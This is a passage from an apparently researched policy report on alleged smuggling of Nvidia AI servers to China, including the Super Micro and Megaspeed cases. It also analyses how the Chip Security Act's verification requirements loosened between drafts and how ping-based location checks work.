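| ALX Solutions, California | Two people shipped Nvidia chips to China illegally | Charges |
| Tampa, Florida | Four people sent hundreds of chips through Malaysia | Charges |
| Aperia, Singapore | Four people lied to get Nvidia servers, then sent them to China | Fraud case, one plea of not guilty |

### The Super Micro case

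Super Micro, a Californian company, builds Nvidia's chips into servers. Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder, sat on its board and ran business development. The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* accuses him of conspiring with Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker, to divert servers to China. The three allegedly had a company in Southeast Asia, which prosecutors identify only as "Company-1", order the servers as if for its own use. Prosecutors say the company received them through Taiwan and sent them on to China in unmarked boxes.

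The $2.5 billion figure covers everything Company-1 bought from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025. In March, prosecutors gave a value for the servers that reached China only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth arrived. But their December indictment describes a scheme to divert more than $2.5 billion of servers, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026).

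As Company-1's orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff held up shipments and began audits. Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds lifted. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), Chang also arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases, so that Company-1 would appear to have enough data-centre space for the servers it was buying.

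The group also allegedly kept thousands of dummy servers, non-working copies of machines already in China. It put them in a warehouse for a Super Micro audit in August 2025 and reused some for a Commerce Department inspection that December. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing the dummies, including moving serial-number stickers onto them.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and his trial has reportedly moved from November 2026 to March 2027 (Patel, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, 2026). Chang remains a fugitive. Sun's plea makes it hard to argue that there was no scheme, but it does not establish what Liaw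 knew or did.

Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, said in March that the three men had deceived the company, which cut its ties with them. Its independent directors then began investigating the conduct and the company's overall trade compliance. In December the company blamed "three rogue individuals".

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a cloud computing company in Singapore and a former Nvidia customer. US authorities began investigating it in 2024 and made an in-person check there in June 2025, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the same month, as Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports.

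On 8 December 2026 prosecutors connected Megaspeed to the Super Micro case. The Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announces charges against a new defendant, the Chinese businessman Shuwei Shao, for allegedly conspiring with Liaw and Chang to send servers to China, partly for Megaspeed and its customers. Shao, who is a fugitive, allegedly financed the purchases, coordinated the shipments and used his own companies to hide who the servers were for. The department said one of those companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

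According to prosecutors, as reported in Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), Super Micro put a hold on Megaspeed in February 2025. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to order more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese company and texted him that Megaspeed was the real buyer. The hold suggests that Megaspeed was not Company-1, which received large numbers of Super Micro servers that April and May.

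Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed, which says it runs a "legitimate and lawful business". In December 2025 it said that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had inspected it repeatedly over six months and found no evidence of illicit transfers. In November 2026 it hired an American law firm to count its GPUs and check its compliance, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

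The earlier inspections are weaker evidence than they sound because, if the Super Micro indictment is right, people in this trade had thousands of dummy servers to show inspectors. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said Nvidia blacklisted Megaspeed because it would not open some boxes. But prosecutors have not publicly accused Megaspeed of using dummies, and the law firm's new count could clear the company if the firm opened every server and matched the chips inside to Nvidia's sales records.

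The indictment has drawn unusual attention because Jensen Huang admitted to an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. US officials accuse her of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. The indictment does not allege wrongdoing by her. *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that the affair and his testimony about it helped move chip bills through Congress. Neither shows how many chips reached China.

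### Two orders that failed

The sellers' checks worked in the case announced on 25 March 2026. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* accuses Stanley Yi Zheng of Hong Kong and two Americans, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English, of using the names of Thai companies to buy servers for China. In October 2023 English ordered 750 servers for about $170 million, 600 of them with controlled chips. He certified that none were going to China and later paid more than $20 million toward the order.

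The plan began to fail in January 2024, when English asked the seller to include Zheng and Kelly in emails about a compliance review. The seller noticed that Zheng's company was based in China and that nobody from the Thai company was on the list of recipients. Nvidia then tried and failed to verify the Thai customer. The sale collapsed, and so did a second order for 500 servers in April. Prosecutors quote a message in which Zheng told Kelly to take China out of a sales pitch because it would attract the US government's attention.

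Agents arrested Zheng on 22 March 2026, and prosecutors asked the court to hold him without bail. The other two surrendered three days later. Nvidia and Super Micro tipped off the authorities, according to The Daily Signal's account of the criminal complaint.

In early 2024, Super Micro turned down a $170 million order from three outsiders after fairly ordinary questions. That same year it began selling to Company-1, which went on to buy about 15 times as much. If prosecutors are right, the main difference between the two cases was that a member of Super Micro's board was helping Company-1.

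### What the schemes have in common

Usually a buyer in China works through a middleman, who finds a company outside China to pose as the customer. The seller ships the chips to a country where they do not need a licence, or to an address in the United States, and someone else sends them on with false paperwork. Each participant may know only the next one in the chain.

A site visit would have exposed some of the false customers. In the Florida case, the defendants allegedly used a fake real estate business in Tampa as a front, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Accuses Four of Smuggling Advanced Nvidia Chips to China* (2025). In California, ALX Solutions named a customer in Singapore on a $28 million invoice from 2023. A US export control officer there could not confirm that the chips had arrived, and the customer did not exist at the address given, according to Devdiscourse's *Two Chinese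 nationals in California accused of illegally shipping Nvidia AI chips*. These cases are a good argument for the bill to station more officers abroad, although officers might have more trouble detecting convincing dummy equipment in a warehouse.

The Texas case is smaller than the Super Micro case but better established, because Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. The Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* says they and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025, using falsified shipping papers. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for the scheme. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, with sentencing set for February 2026. The department publicised the case in December 2025,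 the month of President Trump's H200 announcement.

Prosecutors also charged Fanyue Gong, who owns a New York technology company, and Benlin Yuan, who runs the Virginia subsidiary of a large Beijing IT company. Gong's associates allegedly bought chips through intermediaries who claimed the customers were in the United States or in countries that needed no licence. Yuan allegedly helped organise inspections of the relabelled chips and hide where they were going. H.R. 6331 would order a study of purchases by American subsidiaries of Chinese companies, though prosecutors do not say that Yuan's company bought these chips.

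Singapore is prosecuting similar conduct as fraud. Prosecutors there accuse Alan Wei Zhaolun, an executive at Aperia Group, and three others of misrepresenting themselves to obtain Nvidia servers that went on to China. Hess (2026) reports in *Exec pleads no guilty in Singapore over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips* that Wei pleaded not guilty. Such cases help US enforcement because the defendants and witnesses are within reach of a local court. By contrast, two of the four people charged in the Super Micro case have never appeared in a US court.

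BIS's November 2026 rule lets officials examine the supposed customer before chips leave for Malaysia or Singapore, which they could not do before. But smugglers can try other countries. Liaw, for example, allegedly turned to a Japanese company after Super Micro blocked Megaspeed.

These cases offer less support for the bill that would extend the time limit for bringing charges from five years to ten. The chip controls date from October 2022, so the five-year limit cannot block any prosecution under them before October 2027. It could matter after that, because charges can take years. The Super Micro scheme allegedly began around October 2023, almost two and a half years before the first charges.

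### Nvidia's answer

In August 2025, after prosecutors charged the two people at ALX, Nvidia said the case showed that "smuggling is a nonstarter". It argued that it sells mainly to well-known partners who help ensure compliance, and that diverted products get no service, support or updates.

The Super Micro case seriously weakens the first argument, because Super Micro was a well-known partner and one of its founders is now a defendant. The second argument is partly right, since losing support must make a smuggled chip less useful. But more than $50 million from China helped fund Hsu's purchases, and the buyers behind Company-1 allegedly took servers worth ten times that much in a few weeks. The funders and buyers presumably expected to get the machines working.

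Nvidia's due diligence process worked in the Thai case, though the three men made the scheme easy to detect by introducing a Chinese company into their own compliance review. Nvidia said the case proved "that our due diligence process works well", according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*, but a blocked order doesn't show how many others got through.

Nvidia has had to retreat from its earlier position on Megaspeed. It had said that claims of diversion by the company were "thoroughly investigated and debunked last year", according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). In early December 2026 Huang told lawmakers that Nvidia had not found evidence of such diversion but would "get to the bottom" of it. Nvidia also delayed its quarterly report that week, saying it was examining possible export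 control violations. The indictment followed within days. It does not accuse Nvidia or Huang, and Attorney General Todd Blanche has said his department has no evidence that Huang broke the law.

Huang also made a better argument under oath, saying that diversion was hard for Nvidia to control because it probably happened at its "customer's customer's customer" (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). This fits the alleged Super Micro route, in which Super Micro was Nvidia's customer, Company-1 was Super Micro's, and the buyers in China were Company-1's. But it is different from claiming that smuggling is a nonstarter. If a chipmaker cannot see that far down the chain, its assurances about where the chips end up are not very reliable, and the case for checking the chips themselves is stronger.

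### From dollars to chips

The main indictments give values in dollars, but the failed Thai order allows a rough conversion to chips. Its servers cost about $227,000 each, and such servers usually hold eight GPUs. At that price, the $510 million of servers that allegedly went to China in spring 2025 contained about 18,000 chips, and the full $2.5 billion would have bought about 88,000. The real numbers are probably lower, since some of the servers used the newer B200, which costs more. Hsu's $160 million would add roughly 6,000 chips, including some that never left. The Megaspeed charges don't add to the total, because they cover the same $2.5 billion.

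Even the lower figure of 18,000 chips would be enough for one laboratory to perform 10²⁶ operations in a little over five months, if the chips were as fast as the H200. With 88,000, it would need about a month. The indictments refer to several customers, however, so probably no single laboratory got them all.

The legal trade can be much larger than smuggling. Nvidia's licensed sales to China were $2.4 billion in one quarter, almost as much as Company-1 allegedly bought in two years. The 600,000 H200s reportedly held up in Hong Kong would be about seven times the upper figure for the Super Micro case. However, smugglers can supply chips that licensed sellers generally cannot, such as the B200, which prosecutors list among the chips in that case.

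Chinese companies can also use restricted chips without importing them by renting computing power in other countries. The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reports that some were trying to rent more in November because they feared new restrictions.

None of these figures estimates total smuggling, because prosecutors know only about the schemes that someone noticed, which may be the careless ones or the largest. The delay before charges also makes smuggling in recent years look smaller than it was. Prosecutors announced the Super Micro case about ten months after the alleged rush of shipments in spring 2025, and a similar scheme that began in 2026 might not reach a court until 2028.

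## What would the Chip Security Act require?

The Chip Security Act would order the Commerce Department to ensure there is a way to check whether AI data-centre chips sold abroad have gone illegally to China. The May 2025 version required the chips to have location checks. Later versions also accept auditor visits and assurances from trusted companies, and let Commerce choose among these methods.

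### How the requirement loosened

Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) on 15 May 2025 with four Democrats and three other Republicans. A companion bill, the US Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), was introduced a week earlier.

Huizenga's original text gave Commerce 180 days to require "chip security mechanisms that implement location verification" on controlled chips before they were exported, moved from one foreign country to another or transferred within one. It also required licence holders, by the same deadline, to start reporting credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. Commerce also had to study stronger measures and impose any it judged appropriate. The measures to be studied included ways to check what a chip is computing and to change how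 an illegally acquired chip functions.

The July 2025 draft of the *Chip Security Act* softened the earlier text. It extended the deadline to a year and counted audits and company certifications as security mechanisms, though the mechanisms still had to verify location. It also added a waiver and a clause stating the bill did not direct Commerce to require kill switches, which disable a chip remotely.

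The US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), a discussion draft of 29 August, required only a mechanism that "permits" location verification. A chip that could report its location would meet that wording even if nobody ever checked. The draft no longer included the study of ways to alter illegally acquired chips. It was also plainly unfinished. Commerce had two years to complete an assessment but had to report the results to Congress after one year, and in a bracketed note the drafters asked what record the bill required anyone to keep.

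The Foreign Affairs Committee approved a substitute version of the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026 (Ripon Advance, *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*). Its central requirement, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), no longer mentions location. Exported chips would need a mechanism that "enables reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted them to a destination of concern, "to the maximum extent practicable".

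Huizenga then filed a version as an amendment to the defence bill, which the U.S. House of Representatives dates 28 June 2026. It replaces "to the maximum extent practicable" with "to the extent consistent with the recommendations" that Commerce sends to Congress. Commerce would therefore largely define its own obligation. If it recommended only audits, it would not have to require anything more.

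| Version | What an exported chip would need | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025, as introduced | Mechanisms that carry out location verification | 180 days |
| July 2025 draft | The same, with audits and certifications among the possible mechanisms | One year |
| August 2025 draft | A mechanism that permits location verification | One year |
| March 2026, approved by the committee | A mechanism that allows reliable checks for illegal diversion, as far as practicable | One year |
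| June 2026 amendment | The same, as far as Commerce's recommendations go | One year |

According to The Business Times, the final defence bill of 8 December, the US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), includes the act. The deadlines, definitions and powers discussed below come from the June amendment, and negotiators may have changed them before December.

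### What would count as a chip security mechanism

The June text defines a chip security mechanism as a physical security measure or one that works through software, firmware or hardware. Firmware is the basic software built into a device. The text gives four possibilities:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site
- periodic attestations that all the chips are accounted for, from a company with its headquarters in the United States, one of its subsidiaries or another organisation that Commerce considers reliable
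- ping-based checks, in which the chip answers a signal from a trusted server and the delay limits how far away it can be
- any other method, or combination of methods, that Commerce decides can show with significant confidence that nobody has illegally diverted the chip

Commerce, not the exporter, decides which of these is enough, and it can set different requirements for different regions and companies. It could accept an attestation from an American cloud company with its own data centre in Britain, and require ping checks from a new company in Malaysia. This would concentrate the burden where smuggling is most likely, but it would also give smugglers a reason to look for buyers in countries with lighter requirements.

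An American company can use attestations only if it keeps continuous, secure control of the chips and handles their operation, repair and disposal. A cloud company that runs its own servers could meet this condition, but a company that makes servers and sells them could not. The text mentions only American companies and their subsidiaries, so it is unclear whether the condition also applies to the foreign organisations that Commerce considers reliable. The final rule should close this gap, because a foreign operator with looser control could otherwise vouch for its own chips.

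The audit option has a more obvious weakness. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal experience, points out that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced, so a company could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. The objection is sound, given the dummy servers that prosecutors describe in the Super Micro case, though the text does not rule out surprise visits.

The mechanism also has to establish less than it did in 2025. Under the original reporting duty, a licence holder had to tell BIS about any chip that was not at its licensed location. Under the June text, the mechanism has to show only whether a chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or another that Commerce names. If a Malaysian buyer secretly moved its servers to Indonesia, a mechanism could miss the move and still satisfy this requirement.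 But the narrower requirement is much easier to meet. For example, a check that places a chip within 1,000 kilometres of Kuala Lumpur is enough to rule out China, even though it cannot identify the building.

The requirement does not cover Chinese companies that rent chips in other countries. Commerce's initial study would cover chips that someone has illegally "diverted or accessed", but the mechanism only has to detect diversion. It is also unclear what the mechanism should detect in China, where some H200 sales are legal. If a licensed chip moved from a commercial data centre in Beijing to a nearby military laboratory, it would already have been in a destination of concern, and a ping check accurate to a few hundred kilometres would not detect the move.

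### The timetable

All the deadlines run from the day the bill becomes law. The dates below assume that this happens on 1 January 2027.

| Step | Deadline | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce starts assessing possible mechanisms | Immediately | 1 January 2027 |
| Commerce tells Congress which mechanisms it plans to propose | 210 days | 30 July 2027 |
| Commerce publishes a proposed rule | 270 days | 28 September 2027 |
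| Commerce issues the final rule and the requirement begins | One year | 1 January 2028 |
| Commerce reports on possible enhancements | Two years | 1 January 2029 |
| Commerce makes the last of three annual follow-up reports | Five years | 1 January 2032 |

The tightest part of the schedule is the 95 days between the proposed and final rules. In that time companies would have to comment, and Commerce would have to read the comments and revise the rule. In the proposed rule, Commerce would have to invite views on which companies the requirement covers and how they should share information securely, and explain how the requirement fits with foreign privacy laws and laws that keep data inside a country. BIS can usually skip the proposal and comment stage.

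Rehman objects that a year is too long and notes that Commerce could move faster, since the deadlines are maximums. The delay matters because the requirement applies only when someone exports, re-exports or transfers a chip, so it wouldn't cover chips already abroad until they are re-exported or transferred. Anyone planning to divert chips would have a reason to order them during 2027. But a year is not long for Commerce to choose methods that have to work in dozens of countries, and the original 180 days left almost no time for public comment.

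The first rule could require only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill becomes law. This protects companies from being ordered to use technology that is still in development. If a better method appeared in mid-2027, Commerce could not require it under the act until the review of enhancements. Each review would have to consider how much an enhancement costs, whether it slows the chip or creates new vulnerabilities, and how much smugglers would have to spend to defeat it on a large scale.

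Commerce would then have up to two years to require an enhancement, so an improvement it identified in January 2029 might not reach exported chips until January 2031. Commerce might never require the improvement, because under the June text it "may" require enhancements it considers appropriate, whereas the 2025 versions used "shall".

### Reports, records and the waiver

The June text no longer requires the final rule to make companies report suspected diversion. Instead, the rule "may include" a requirement to tell BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern. Companies would first get a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. The requirement would also cover evidence of tampering.

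If Commerce adopted this duty, it would be stronger than the original one. Under the May 2025 wording, a licence holder would have had to report only if it obtained credible information that something was wrong, so a company that never looked would have had nothing to report. Under the June wording, a missing response is itself a reason to report. If Commerce did not adopt the duty, a company could learn that 500 chips had stopped responding and not be required under the act to report it.

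Commerce could also keep a record of the location and current user of each exported chip. The 2025 text would have let it demand information for the record only from companies with an export licence or other authorisation. The June text extends this power to anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding, distributing or exporting the chips. This is a substantial tightening because smuggling chains often run through companies that have never applied for a licence. Commerce could ask a warehouse owner or a shipping agent what happened to a particular server, though getting an answer from a company abroad may still be difficult.

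Breaking any of these rules would count as a violation of ECRA and carry the same penalties. The act would also come under ECRA's section on administrative procedure, which protects BIS from most of the lawsuits companies normally use to challenge federal rules. An exporter that thought the final rule was unreasonable would have to rely mainly on the comment period, the waiver or Congress.

The waiver has become harder to use since 2025. The July and August drafts let Commerce waive requirements on seven days' notice if it had already issued a foreign direct product rule and foreign chips were still undermining the act. The June text requires 30 days' notice and three conclusions, which Commerce would reach with the State, Defense and Energy Departments:

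- The mechanisms place an undue burden on US competitiveness.
- Using them is inconsistent with US national security interests.
- Commerce's other export control powers have not dealt adequately with the problems caused by large numbers of foreign chips outside the act.

If data centres in Southeast Asia started buying Huawei chips in large numbers because American ones came with inspections, Commerce could not grant a waiver for that reason alone. It would also have to conclude that the mechanisms harmed national security and that its other powers had failed, and send Congress a detailed quantitative analysis. Congress would not vote on the waiver, however, so the decision would depend mainly on the administration's own judgment.

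### What the bill does not direct Commerce to do

The June text has a list of "rules of construction", which tell officials and judges how not to read the law. Nobody may read it as directing Commerce to:

- require anything that may hinder how a chip works, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area
- require anything that would meaningfully undermine a chip's cybersecurity
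- demand location checks that need physical changes to hardware
- place duties on companies that fabricate chips but do not design them
- cover chips that nobody designs or markets for AI data centres
- apply the requirements to chips inside the United States

These clauses limit what the act requires, but they do not prohibit anything. Another rule preserves Commerce's other enforcement powers, and BIS can already attach conditions to export licences, so in principle it could still demand a kill switch. The bill therefore does not guarantee foreign buyers that Washington will never be able to switch off their data centres.

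The act does not require a kill switch, so it could help BIS detect smuggling but could not stop a smuggled chip from working. If 1,000 chips reached Shenzhen, BIS might learn that they were missing, fine the seller and block its next shipment, but the chips would still be used to train models.

The hardware clause became less restrictive between the 2025 drafts and June 2026. The drafts said the bill did not direct Commerce to mandate any "hardware-based" location check. The June version excludes only checks that require physical changes, so Commerce could require one that uses security features already in the chip. A software or firmware update is also much cheaper than redesigning a chip already in production.

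The exemption for fabricators means that TSMC would have no duties under the security requirement for the chips it makes for Nvidia. Nvidia, as the designer, could have duties, as could a company that both designs and makes chips. The exemption for products outside AI data centres protects makers of gaming cards, even if a buyer fills a data centre with them. The definitions also leave out central processors and most chips for routing network traffic.

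The exclusion of chips inside the United States is the most serious gap. Smugglers can claim to be buying for American customers, as intermediaries in the Texas case allegedly did, and the seller would then not have to include any mechanism. The smuggler would break the law by exporting the chips, but would be unlikely to install a tracking system first. Chip designers might put the same software on every chip because one version is simpler to maintain, but nobody would have to run it on a chip in the United States.

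### A sale to Malaysia

Suppose the bill becomes law on 1 January 2027, and Commerce chooses ping checks for new buyers in Southeast Asia and includes the reporting duty in its final rule. In March 2028, a Malaysian data-centre company orders 100 servers, each with eight Nvidia GPUs, from an American manufacturer. At the price in the failed Thai order, the servers would cost about $22.7 million.

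The server maker applies to BIS for an export licence, which sales to Malaysia have needed since November 2026. Under the Act, it would also have to make sure the GPUs have working ping software. Nvidia would presumably supply the software, because it designed the chips, but the final rule would have to specify which company is responsible. TSMC, which made the chips, would not have to do anything.

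In May the servers arrive near Kuala Lumpur, where the Malaysian company installs them and lets the ping software run. BIS can record the location and user of all 800 GPUs, and can ask the server maker, the shipping company or the data centre for that information.

In September, 16 GPUs in two servers stop responding. The company responsible for the checks has a reasonable time to find out why. Technicians find a broken network card in one server and replace the card. They cannot find the other server, so the company reports its eight GPUs missing to BIS, which can send an officer to the site. Within weeks, BIS has a reason to investigate, although the report does not prove that the GPUs are in China.

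If the Malaysian company sells 50 of its servers to another company in Kuala Lumpur in 2029, the requirement applies again because the sale is a transfer within a foreign country, even though no chip crosses a border. Commerce might demand a different mechanism from the new owner.

If the server maker had shipped the original order without the ping software, it would have risked a civil fine of up to twice the value of the sale, or about $45 million. If it had shipped the same servers in March 2027, it would have needed a licence but no security mechanism. If the buyer had been the Malaysian subsidiary of an American cloud company, Commerce might have accepted periodic attestations instead of ping checks.

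The bill lets the Commerce Department choose the verification method, and whether the act would expose a missing server depends on that choice. If the department chose audits, an auditor who gave two weeks' notice might find 100 servers in their racks and not notice that one was a dummy with the right serial number.

### What it would cost

The Congressional Budget Office estimated in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (1 May 2026) that the version approved in March would give BIS enough extra work for ten full-time employees. At an average of $240,000 each a year, they would cost $12 million between 2026 and 2031. The yearly cost would be about half a percent of BIS's requested 2027 budget.

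The budget office's estimate covers writing regulations, processing licence applications, identifying unlicensed exporters and preparing reports. It does not list inspecting data centres or keeping a record of every exported chip. Ten staff would be enough only if companies did most of the checking, because BIS has few officers abroad and would need many more people to do the audits itself.

The budget office also concluded that the bill's mandates on private companies would cost less than $214 million a year, the threshold in federal law for a large mandate. That estimate leaves out most of the likely cost to the industry. Exporters have no right to a licence, so the budget office does not treat the conditions for getting or keeping one as mandates. It counted only the cost to companies that do not need a licence but would have to answer Commerce's questions, and it expected them to have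 the information already.

That figure would exclude the cost of developing ping software, hiring auditors and investigating chips that stop responding. If security mechanisms added 1% to the price of a $227,000 server, exporters of 100,000 servers would pay $227 million. That total would exceed the threshold, but none of it would count. The June amendment requires Commerce to analyse the costs before it recommends any mechanism, so the first official estimate of the cost to industry would probably come in the report due after 210 days.

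The budget office expects BIS to deny more licences under the bill, but thinks that "very few" additional people or companies would face penalties.

### The sponsors' case and the industry's objections

After the March vote, Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued that if the United States is going to export advanced chips, it needs confidence that the Chinese military will not get them (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). His argument explains why the bill appeals both to members who want more exports and to members who want fewer, since both can want to know where the chips go. How much confidence the bill would provide depends on which mechanisms Commerce chooses.

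In the bill the committee approved, ping-based location checks were only one of several options. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, said in the same statement that the bill would advance President Trump's AI Action Plan "by implementing location verification", which better describes the version he cosponsored in May 2025. FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026), which urged members the day before the vote to support the bill, also overstated its requirements by saying that it would require chip manufacturers to adopt technical measures, since an audit does not need any new technology. Huizenga described the bill more accurately as "scaling up best security practices and encouraging innovative technologies".

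The sponsors also argued, in the opening of the original bill, that security mechanisms could allow more flexible export controls, with larger and faster shipments to more countries. The August 2025 draft would have required Commerce to develop faster licensing for chips with enhanced mechanisms. Under the June text, Commerce would instead decide on incentives itself and submit any recommendations for relaxing controls on chips that have the mechanisms. Malaysian buyers, who now need licences, would benefit if Commerce acted on such a recommendation, but the bill gives them no right to easier treatment.

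The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip industry's main trade group, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). This was a reasonable objection to the original bill, which required location checks on every covered chip within 180 days, but it is much weaker against the later versions. By March, drafts had included audits and attestations for eight months, and companies already use audits. Under the June amendment, the mechanisms Commerce recommends should be technically feasible and cost-effective.

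Nvidia, a member of the association, has reportedly been less doubtful in private. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had responded to the technical requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster wants the bill to pass, and he said Nvidia never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. If his account is right, Nvidia, which would have to do much of the engineering, does not share its trade group's main objection. A feasible check might still be unreliable or insecure.

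Huizenga said that the March version benefited from "industry feedback", and the changes to the text support this. The longer deadline, the choice of mechanisms, the exemption for fabricators and the clause on physical changes to hardware all reduce the burden on companies. Rehman assumes that industry lobbying lengthened the deadlines. This is plausible, but the drafts do not show who asked for each change.

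The remaining commercial risk is that foreign customers will prefer chips without inspections or tracking. The bill applies equally to Nvidia's American rivals, so Nvidia would not lose business to AMD, but a buyer who objected to the checks could turn to Huawei. Commerce would have to assess foreign competition every year, which should reveal such a shift. But some of those customers might already have built their data centres around Huawei's chips by the time Commerce had met all three conditions for a waiver.

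## Can a chip's location be checked reliably?

Current technology can already show that a working chip is near Kuala Lumpur and not in China. Showing which building it is in, or who is using it, is much harder, and no electronic method can locate a chip that is switched off or still in its box. The Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department choose between measuring how long signals take to travel to and from the chip, sending auditors, and accepting the owner's word, so the act's value depends on how reliable each method is.

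### How a ping works

Phones find their position with GPS, but satellite signals rarely get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake. In 2024 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, recommended timing a short message, or ping, instead. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by Brass and Aarne, describes a check that works roughly like this:

1. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
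2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result.
3. The server checks the signature, which shows exactly which chip replied, and stops the clock.
4. The server works out the greatest distance the signal could have covered in that time.

Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the reply in advance. The formula for the last step is:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

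Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. If a chip's reply reaches the server within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. Such a reply to a server in Kuala Lumpur would show that the chip is not in China, because even the island of Hainan is about 1,900 km away.

Congested networks and indirect cable routes slow a chip's reply, and any added delay makes the chip look farther away than it is. An owner in Shanghai therefore cannot make a chip seem close to Kuala Lumpur by delaying its reply. A fast reply is good evidence that a chip is nearby, but a chip that replies slowly may be nearby too.

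Brass and Aarne illustrate this with real network times. A signal takes about 4.7 milliseconds to get from Tokyo to Osaka, so a server in Osaka could confirm that a chip in Tokyo is within 933 km, which rules out China. From Shanghai the signal takes about 24 milliseconds, which gives a limit of 4,848 km, although the true distance is about 1,400 km. A circle that large includes both Japan and much of China, so the test would not show which country the chip was in. But if the owner had registered it in Tokyo, BIS would have a good reason to ask why the signal took so long.

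Some internet routes are so slow that the delay can't rule out any location on Earth. The average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai takes about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is nine times as far from Seoul. At 356 milliseconds, the formula gives a limit of 35,600 km, but no two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart.

A more cautious regulator could replace the speed of light in fibre with its speed in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, which no signal can exceed. The 10-millisecond reply would then put the chip within 1,500 km instead of 1,000. But IAPS warns that, more than half the time, this standard might fail to clear a chip that is where its owner says it is.

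### Servers, keys and silent chips

The server has to be closer to the chip than the chip is to the nearest forbidden country, and preferably much closer. Qingdao is about 600 km from Seoul, so a server in Seoul could rule out Qingdao as the chip's location only if the reply arrived in under 6 milliseconds. For a server in Gdansk, about 100 km from the Russian territory of Kaliningrad, the limit would be 1 millisecond. Brass and Aarne thought a few servers would be enough for each distant region, such as South America or Australia, but that East Asia might need one for every major city.

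Using several servers narrows the chip's possible location to the area where all their circles overlap, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) illustrates. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the Chip Security Act, puts the median accuracy at about 60 miles (100 km) and calls this enough for "near perfect country-level accuracy". That claim is fair for Malaysia but overstated for Gdansk. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology gives a best case of about 20 miles, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Even 20-mile accuracy would not distinguish two data centres in the same city.

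A different kind of test could show whether a large group of chips is still together. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) suggests setting a computing task that only many machines in one place could finish in time. This could help detect a buyer who had secretly sold half the chips in a data centre, but in 2024 it was only a proposal.

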